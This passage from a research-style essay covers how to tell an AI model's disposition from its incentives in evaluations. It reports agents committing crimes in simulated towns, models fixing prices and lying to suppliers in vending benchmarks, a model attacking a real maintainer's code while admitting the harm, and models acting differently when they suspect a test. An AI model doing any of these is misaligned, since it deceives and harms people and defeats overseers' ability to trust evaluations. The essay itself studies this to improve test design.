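| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

They call the changes "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms around it. Grok's agents may well have calmed down among less violent neighbors, but Grok played all ten characters in its own town and only three in the mixed one, where Gemini played the conflict mediator, Anchor. A fairer comparison would use the same characters in both towns.

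Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper attributes to individual agents in the mixed town. (The paper's total is well below the 352 crimes on Emergence AI's own page.) Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed three, although its role was the one that called for physical confrontations. Agents running on the same model differed so much that a single town is a poor guide to how that model usually behaves.

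Claude's violations all came from one agent, Kade. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade may have been disposed to retaliate from the start, like the footballers who fouled back. Nobody committed a crime in Claude's own town, so a Claude agent disposed to retaliate would have behaved the same there as one that wasn't.

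Crime in the mixed town eventually leveled off. Emergence AI's page gives the simpler explanation that seven of the ten agents had died, while Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint.

Outside commentators doubt how much the towns reveal about real conduct. A Substack article, also called *Emergence World*, points out that the designers chose the tools and incentives, each town had only ten agents, chance affected the results, and nobody had independently audited them. Emergence AI says it isn't making causal claims about the models, but in the Live Science article *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, its researchers said the long runs gave agents time to develop "distinct personality traits."

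### Vending machines ranked by money

In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, gives models a clearer goal. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. According to the prompt, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

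In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with or pay one another. Andon Labs scores each model individually. An online profile of the company, *Andon Labs*, quotes a further instruction from a test of Claude Mythos Preview, which said that only the most profitable agents would continue operating after the year and "the others will be shut down." Under that instruction, an agent's profit relative to the others matters as well as its absolute profit.

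A price-fixing episode from July 2026 shows the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and its rivals, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, each paid $1.50 per drink. According to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. As an invented example, suppose 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly if prices are equal.

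| Sol's price | Sol's daily profit | Each rival's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| $2.14 | $57.60 | $0 |

Undercutting gains Sol $38.10 on the first day. If the rivals then cut their prices until nobody makes a profit, Sol loses that gain within two days. A player who cares only about its own money should therefore keep the agreement for most of the year if its rivals watch prices closely. But if everyone keeps the agreement, all three stay level, so a player who has to finish first needs some way to get ahead, such as breaking it.

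The model that broke the most agreements didn't win that round, though. Opus 5 broke eleven, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The Japanese site TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but that was its average when it ran a machine alone.

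Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports the newest Arena results. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and averaged $10,530, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at $8,094 and Grok 4.7 at $7,930. None of the models fixed prices, but all of them lied to suppliers, at least when running a machine alone. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This rule excludes most honest mistakes, unlike the measures of broken promises in Diplomacy.

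### How much the goal explains

Refusing refunds and inventing rival quotes both save money, so a model judged only on its balance has an incentive to do both. But the goal doesn't require either. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo average, $15,515, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Perhaps Astra negotiated well enough not to need lies, while a weaker negotiator had more to gain from them.

Successive Claude models also behaved differently in the same benchmark. The table draws on Claude World for Opus 4.6, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the reports on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

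| Model | Price-fixing in the Arena | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Organized a cartel of all its rivals | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | Joined cartels, but less than earlier models | None found |
| Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five games | Yes |
| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | None in four games | Yes |

The models faced different rivals, and one agent's proposal can draw the others into a cartel, so what happens in a game depends on who is playing, as it did in the towns. The wording of the instruction may also have changed. Claude World quotes the instruction to Opus 4.6 as "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance."

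Even so, Opus 5.5's record is good evidence of a disposition. It considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, so it had noticed the opportunity. A player that cared only about money would have had a reason both to fix prices and to lie to suppliers, but Opus 5.5 only lied to suppliers. Its restraint seems specific to one kind of misconduct, much as the children in Mischel and Shoda's study were aggressive only in certain situations.

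Models also differed within one market in the June games, where Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to fix prices and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a gap that chance would produce about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but a larger share of its emails also concerned coordination.

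### Did the models think it was real?

Some of the models recognized that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because "customers are part of the simulation anyway." A model that thinks nobody will be hurt may treat lying as part of the game, so its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat real customers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulation doesn't prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live business.

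Although Fable 5 was aware of the simulation, it still refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation," but fixed prices later in the same run. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect rather than the misconduct that does the most harm.

Suspecting a test can also make a model too cautious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' findings on Claude Fable 5.2, which remembered details from the benchmark's paper. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and ranked 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers.

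Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models compete to make a profit from real businesses. One of the businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. If models that lied to simulated suppliers are honest with real ones, the simulation was probably part of the reason they lied, although the real and simulated businesses also differ in other ways.

### What a milder instruction would add

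In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small, real shop in the company's office for about a month. The prompt set a more modest goal than the Arena's, to "generate profits", and included a warning that the model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. But the model, customers and setting also differed from those in the Arena, so a comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction.

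Andon Labs could test the prompt's effect by running the same models against the same rivals and changing only the prompt. Some games could drop the threat to shut down less profitable agents. If Opus 5 then kept its price agreements, the pressure to finish ahead would probably be why it had broken them. Other games could ask for a reasonable profit instead of the highest possible balance. If Opus 5.5 still invented quotes, the demand for maximum profit could not be the main reason it lied. If it stopped, the lies would look more like obedience to an extreme goal, though a customer who set such a goal would still have to expect lies.

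## How to design a test that separates disposition from incentive

The vending-machine games do not establish the effect of the prompt, and the other cases have similar gaps. For each case, the table lists what varied, what stayed the same, and an explanation that has not been ruled out.

| Case | What varied | What stayed the same | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football clubs | Points for a win | The clubs, with a second competition as a control | Squads changed between the seasons |
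| Footballers | Civil war in the player's home country | League, position and age, by statistical adjustment | Referees may treat some nationalities more strictly |
| Three-way duels | Accuracy, firing order, number of rounds | The players' preferences | Real players may not think that far ahead |
| Diplomacy tournaments | Scoring formula | Map and basic rules | Different people played under each formula |
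| Diplomacy with models as France | Model | Country, opponents, prompt | Some models may be worse at carrying out promises |
| So Long Sucker | Number of chips | The four models | Longer games reward memory and planning |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Termination probability, model | Payoffs | A model may misunderstand the probability |
| Climate policy game | Persona, visible payoffs | Scenarios | Removing the persona also changed the goal |
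| Nuclear crises | Deadline | Models, list of actions | The scenarios changed too |
| Simulated towns | Model | Map, tools, characters | One crime can set off others by chance |
| Vending machines | Model | Market, most of the instructions | The rivals changed too |

Some of these gaps exist because something else changed along with the rule or the player, and others because a difference in skill can look like a difference in character. Running more games of the same kind would not fix either problem.

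### Many values fit the same conduct

Computer scientists study a general version of this problem, called inverse reinforcement learning. An observer watches an agent act and tries to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to how much the agent values each outcome or action. In 2000, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* showed that a large set of reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. In the extreme case, any behavior is optimal for an agent that values every outcome equally.

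One remedy is to watch the same agent in several situations. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reward into two parts:

*total reward = the agent's own values + the reward set by the task*

A driver might value courtesy to pedestrians while the task rewards only parking the car. An observer cannot identify the driver's values from a single task, but can find them by varying the task's reward, much as a shopkeeper could find the most a customer will pay by trying different prices.

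Anna's old choice shows how this works. Option X gave 10 points to the chooser and 12 to Ben, and option Y gave 8 and 3. Suppose a new player, Dana, values each of Ben's points at *w* points of her own, where *w* is somewhere between −1 and 1. If she takes X, the evaluator learns only that *w* is above −2/9, so she could dislike Ben slightly or care about him as much as herself. The evaluator then adds a bonus of *b* points for choosing Y. Dana should take X if:

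*10 + 12w > 8 + b + 3w*, which simplifies to *w > (b − 2) / 9*

| Bonus for Y | Dana takes X if *w* is above | Her choice | Remaining range for *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | X | 0 to 1 |
| 6.5 | 0.5 | Y | 0 to 0.5 |
| 4.25 | 0.25 | X | 0.25 to 0.5 |

Each choice halves the range, so seven choices narrow it to 1/64 of a point. Some ambiguity always remains, because Dana would make the same choices if she cared twice as much about everything, including the points. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats this kind of ambiguity as superficial and shows that suitably chosen environments can remove the rest.

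### Separating present motives from future ones

Dana's choice had no consequences beyond the current round. In a longer game, a player may spare an ally because it values loyalty or because it expects help later, and a single set of rules may not distinguish these motives. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones:

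*chance of choosing an action ∝ exp(value of the action / λ)*

The value includes expected future rewards, and *λ* measures how random the choices are. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer who knows the environment, *λ* and the agent's complete pattern of choices under two discount factors can work out the reward function up to a constant. Observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can also be enough, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions.

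The discount factor, here the chance *c* of another round, helps show whether a player values loyalty itself. Suppose betraying an ally gains 4 points now, while sparing it brings 6 points of help next round if the game continues. Let *u* be the value the player places on loyalty itself. The player should spare its ally if *u + 6c* is above 4. If it spares the ally when *c* is 0.9, *u* could be anything above −1.4, so the player may not value loyalty at all. If it spares the ally when *c* is 0.1, *u* must be above 3.4. Sparing an ally is therefore much better evidence of loyalty when the game is likely to end.

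### Unknown skill makes it worse

These results assume that the agent acts optimally, or with a known amount of randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption and treated behavior as the result of two unknowns, the agent's reward function and how it plans. They showed that any reward function fits any behavior if the observer assumes nothing about the planning. For example, an agent that has the exact reverse of Dana's values, and always picks the option it values least, would make the same choices as Dana in every game, so observing more games cannot rule it out.

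Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and that some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the agent values nothing and just happens to act this way. To rule these out, an observer needs some assumption about the agent's values or planning that doesn't come from its behavior.

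In practice, an evaluator may mistake a player's ordinary error for a value. Suppose Eli cares nothing about Ben but misreads the rules and counts only half of the bonus for Y. He will take X until the bonus exceeds 4, although a self-interested player who understood the rules would switch to Y at 2. An evaluator who assumed that Eli understood the rules would calculate *w = (4 − 2) / 9*, or about 0.22, and conclude that he was mildly kind.

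A control game can reveal this error. If Ben gets the same number of points from X and Y, kindness no longer affects the choice and Eli should switch at 2. If he still switches at 4, the evaluator knows that Eli misjudges the bonus and can correct for it. This assumes that Eli wants more points when his choice doesn't affect anyone else's, which is reasonable if he was told to maximize his points.

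### Eight steps for a fairer test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether some models are more inclined than others to attack their allies.

1. Rotate the seats. Each model should play every seat equally often under every rule. In Diplomacy, seven countries and two scoring formulas make 14 combinations, so ten games of each would take 140 games per model. If that costs too much, a few contrasting countries, such as Austria and England, are better than one.

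2. Fix the opponents. Every model should face the same ones, ideally a weak group in some games and a strong group in others. The evaluator should also record the exact version and settings of every model, because a model's public name doesn't fully identify what the evaluator is testing. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, used a chess variant in which players can secretly change which piece their opponent must capture to win. With the original setup, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite estimated the location of that piece worse than a player who considered every piece equally likely, by 0.053 on an error scale. In a comparison on a single day, rebuilding the test setup lowered the model's error by 0.043, although the model's name stayed the same. Six parts of the setup changed together, so the cause is unknown.

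3. Vary one rule and keep the story. The prompts for the two scoring systems should describe the same map, history and characters. If the rule has a point at which the best strategy changes, as the termination probability does, the evaluator should test values on both sides of it.

4. Work out what a purely self-interested player would do. This is easy in a three-way duel and impossible to do exactly in Diplomacy, but there are substitutes. *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on single positions in the board game Ludo, compares them with a program that searches two moves ahead and with a player that moves at random. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* compares its models with simple rule-based agents in the same game, to see what the game produces without a language model. In a very complex game, the choices of many other models in the same position can serve as a rough benchmark.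 The evaluator should record the prediction before the games begin, so that the results can't influence it.

5. Add payoff-neutral choices, such as a kingmaker's. Saving a suitable position and replaying it lets the evaluator offer the same choice many times.

6. Vary the stated goal. Some prompts could ask the model to finish first, others to collect as many points as possible, and others could give no goal. The actual scoring should stay the same. If a model attacks only when the prompt asks it to finish first, it may simply be obedient. If it also attacks without a goal, the evaluator has better evidence that it tends to compete by default.

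7. Check that the model understands the game. *Indirect tipping* (2026) asked four models about the rules, the history and the current score, in 100 random situations each. All four always knew the lowest and highest possible payoffs. But Llama gave the right payoff for a particular pair of moves only 82% of the time, and counted how often a player had chosen an option correctly only 68% of the time. A model can therefore know the basic rules and still lose track of the game.

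8. Repeat the test in disguise. Allies could become business partners and territory could become shelf space, with the same payoffs. The evaluator should use several wordings of each version, since a model may react to a particular phrase.

Repeating one wording many times is a poor substitute for this last step. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wording as a source of random error that shrinks only when researchers average over several versions. For *W* wordings with *n* games each, the error in a model's average attack rate is roughly:

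*error = √(wording variance / W + game variance / (W × n))*

Suppose that changing the wording typically moves the attack rate by 10 percentage points, and that the model attacks in about half its games. The wording variance is then 10² = 100 and the game variance is 50² = 2,500. With 400 games and a single wording, the error is about 10.3 points. With the same 400 games split evenly across 16 wordings, 25 games each, it is about 3.5 points. The wordings have to describe the same task, because averaging over prompts that imply different goals would hide a real effect.

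Testing in several games also helps show which tendencies carry over from one game to another. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) scored models' conduct in five games and found that two broad dimensions, interpreted as competitiveness and trust in the opponent, accounted for 69% of the differences. This fits the idea of stable dispositions, but the method picks the two dimensions that account for as much as possible, so they would explain a fair share of the differences even if the scores were unrelated. Differences in skill could also affect scores in several games at once.

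### An invented example

An evaluator can use a factorial design, which tests every model under every rule, to help separate disposition from incentive. Suppose models A and B each play many games, half scored by rank and half by points. The table shows how often each model attacks its ally under each rule.

| | Rank counts | Points count | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 20% | 40% |
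| Model B | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Average | 62.5% | 37.5% | 50% |

The average difference between the models is 60 − 40 = 20 points, and the average difference between the rules is 62.5 − 37.5 = 25 points. Neither figure describes both models well. Scoring by rank raises A's attack rate by 40 points but B's by only 10. The 30-point difference between those effects is called the *interaction*.

An evaluator who tested the models only under the rank rule would see 60% and 65% and might conclude they were equally aggressive. Under the points rule alone, B would look almost three times as aggressive as A. The 20-point average would also change under different rules, so it isn't a fixed property of the models.

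The next step is to compare these figures with the self-interested benchmark. Suppose a player that cared only about its score would attack in 70% of games when rank counts and 15% when points count. A is close to the benchmark under both rules, so its low attack rate under the points rule is weak evidence that it is peaceful. B is close to the benchmark when rank counts, but when points count it attacks 40 percentage points more often than the benchmark, which could reflect a hostile disposition.

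The excess could also reflect confusion. Suppose B answers questions about the points rule correctly in half of its games. It attacks in 30% of those games and in 80% of the rest, which gives the overall rate of 55%. Most of the excess would then come from games in which B misunderstood the scoring. The evaluator should clarify the instructions and run the games again, because discarding the games with wrong answers could leave an unusual set of easy games.

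Researchers who leave out the interaction between player and scenario can underestimate how much players differ. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), the scenario accounted for about 39% of the variation in models' answers and the assigned persona for less than 4%. But the analysis had no term for personas that respond differently to different scenarios, so any such differences counted as unexplained variation. *Machine individuality* (2026) had every model rate the same words and included an interaction in its analysis. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from particular models' reactions to particular words, apart from what the models agreed on and any general tendency to rate high or low. Word ratings are very different from strategy games, but the same analysis would work for attacks. *Personas Are Not People* similarly adds a term to its model of human behavior for how a particular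 person responds to a particular context.

### How many games?

The usual formula for comparing two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, gives the number of games for each group:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

Using 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. For rates of 40% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 games per group.

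| What the evaluator wants to detect | Games needed |
|---|---|
| 40% against 60% | About 95 per model |
| A against B when rank counts (60% and 65%) | About 1,470 per model |
| A against B when points count (20% and 55%) | About 26 per model |
| The 30-point interaction | About 77 for each model under each rule |

The last figure comes from applying the same method to all four attack rates, and amounts to just over 300 games in total. Those games would also be enough to detect the average difference between the models. Detecting an interaction half as large would take about four times as many.

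These figures assume independent games. Ten agents that influence one another in a single town may count as little more than one trial, and games aren't independent if the players remember earlier ones. Many of the studies in the first table had far fewer independent games than this, so they could detect only very large differences.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute were testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to insert harmful code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The model wrote that its targets were simulated. One innocent explanation is that it attacked because it thought no real people were involved. If so, better information should have stopped it.

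Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario in a simulation. They stopped the record just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue. They made up to 16 edits, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the model was on the real internet. The edits therefore changed one fact about the scenario and gave increasing evidence for it.

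After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. A simple misunderstanding does not explain the attacks, because the evidence changed the model's answers but not its conduct. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the replays, all except Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm.

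This result also limits what an evaluator can learn from comprehension checks. A wrong answer suggests that a model misunderstands the rules, but a model that answers correctly may still not use that knowledge when it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may affect a model's direct answers differently from its behavior during long, difficult tasks.

Test designers also need to be careful in interpreting the beliefs a model writes down. Mythos 5 often treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. They describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete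 the task. If they are right, the decision to attack partly caused the belief that nobody was real, rather than the other way around.

### Models that recognize a test

The replays were simulations. A model that suspects this may misbehave more because it expects no real harm, as some models may have done in the vending-machine tests. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model may also behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its conduct.

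Both problems arose when Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% or less for three newer Claude models. But Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models mentioned it much more often. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognizing the test. Results from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posed the opposite problem. It tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

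A model's test results could depend heavily on how often it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose two models would each attack in 30% of games they take to be real and 2% of games they recognize as tests. If one recognizes 10% of the tests and the other 90%, the first would attack in about 27% of the tests and the second in about 5%.

| | Recognizes 10% of tests | Recognizes 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
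| Attack rate in the evaluation | 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 2% = 27.2% | 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8% |
| Attack rate in real use, if it takes everything to be real | 30% | 30% |

The second model looks more than five times as safe, although both would do the same harm in use.

Evaluators can look for signs in a model's written reasoning that it suspects a test, and they can ask it after the game what it thought the game was for. Asking earlier could create the suspicion. The two measures can differ considerably. When asked, Mythos 5 said 45% of the time that the scenarios were at least partly a test of its conduct, far more often than it had mentioned this on its own.

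Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with its other runs gives only a rough estimate of how suspicion affects its conduct, because unusual games may cause both suspicion and unusual play. It is better to tell the model in a randomly chosen half of the games that someone will review its conduct. A large difference in conduct between the two halves would show that the model behaves well partly because it thinks someone is watching. A small difference would be reassuring only if the model did not already suspect a test in the other games.

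If a model nearly always suspects a test, evaluators may have to exclude its results from the comparison. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their replays for this reason. But they also advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. Some models say this in real use too, and Mythos 5 was wrong about its targets in July.

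The reasons a model gives for holding back can also separate disposition from opportunity. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 attacked in any of the 100 scenarios. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's mostly described practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack without those obstacles, and an evaluator could test this by removing them.

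### Models that play a role

A model can also act aggressively because the game seems to call for an aggressive character. This can happen even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Payne considered this possibility for his Cold War setting.

In Manoranjan and Gaikwad's climate policy game, even the prompts without personas named each player's role. A model that pollutes as the industrialist under these prompts may be following the payoffs or acting as it thinks industrialists do. To separate these motives, an evaluator could keep the payoffs but replace the role names with "player 1" to "player 4" and the action names with neutral letters. Another version could swap the role names, giving the activist the industrialist's payoffs. The activist's choices should then change if the model follows payoffs, but not if it follows roles.

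Neutral labels also have a drawback, because they make the game look like a textbook exercise. This may encourage the model to calculate or make it easier for the model to tell that it is being tested. An evaluator therefore needs several realistic stories as well as an abstract version. For example, a contest over land could become a dispute over a shared budget or meeting rooms, with the same moves and payoffs. If a model attacks only when the story is about war, the evaluator should report that it tends to be aggressive in war stories, not that it is aggressive in general.

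To separate role-play from test awareness, the evaluator can vary the story and the notice of review independently. Half of the games would be about war and half about a budget, and in half of each group the evaluator would tell the model that someone will review its conduct. If only the story changes the attack rate, role-play is the likelier explanation. If only the notice changes it, the model is probably responding to being watched. If the notice changes it only in the budget games, the model may regard aggression as part of the job in a war game and expect a reviewer to approve.

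Evaluators also can't assume that a persona has the same effect everywhere. *Personas Are Not People* cites research in which models with assigned personas failed to adjust to context as people do, and research in which the same personality prompt produced different conduct in four conversational settings. Evaluators should therefore test a finished product with its own persona under every rule and in every story, and compare underlying models under several personas, including cooperative and selfish ones. A model that keeps sparing its ally under a selfish persona, when it understands that an attack would benefit it, gives better evidence of a cooperative disposition than a model that spares its ally only under a kind one.
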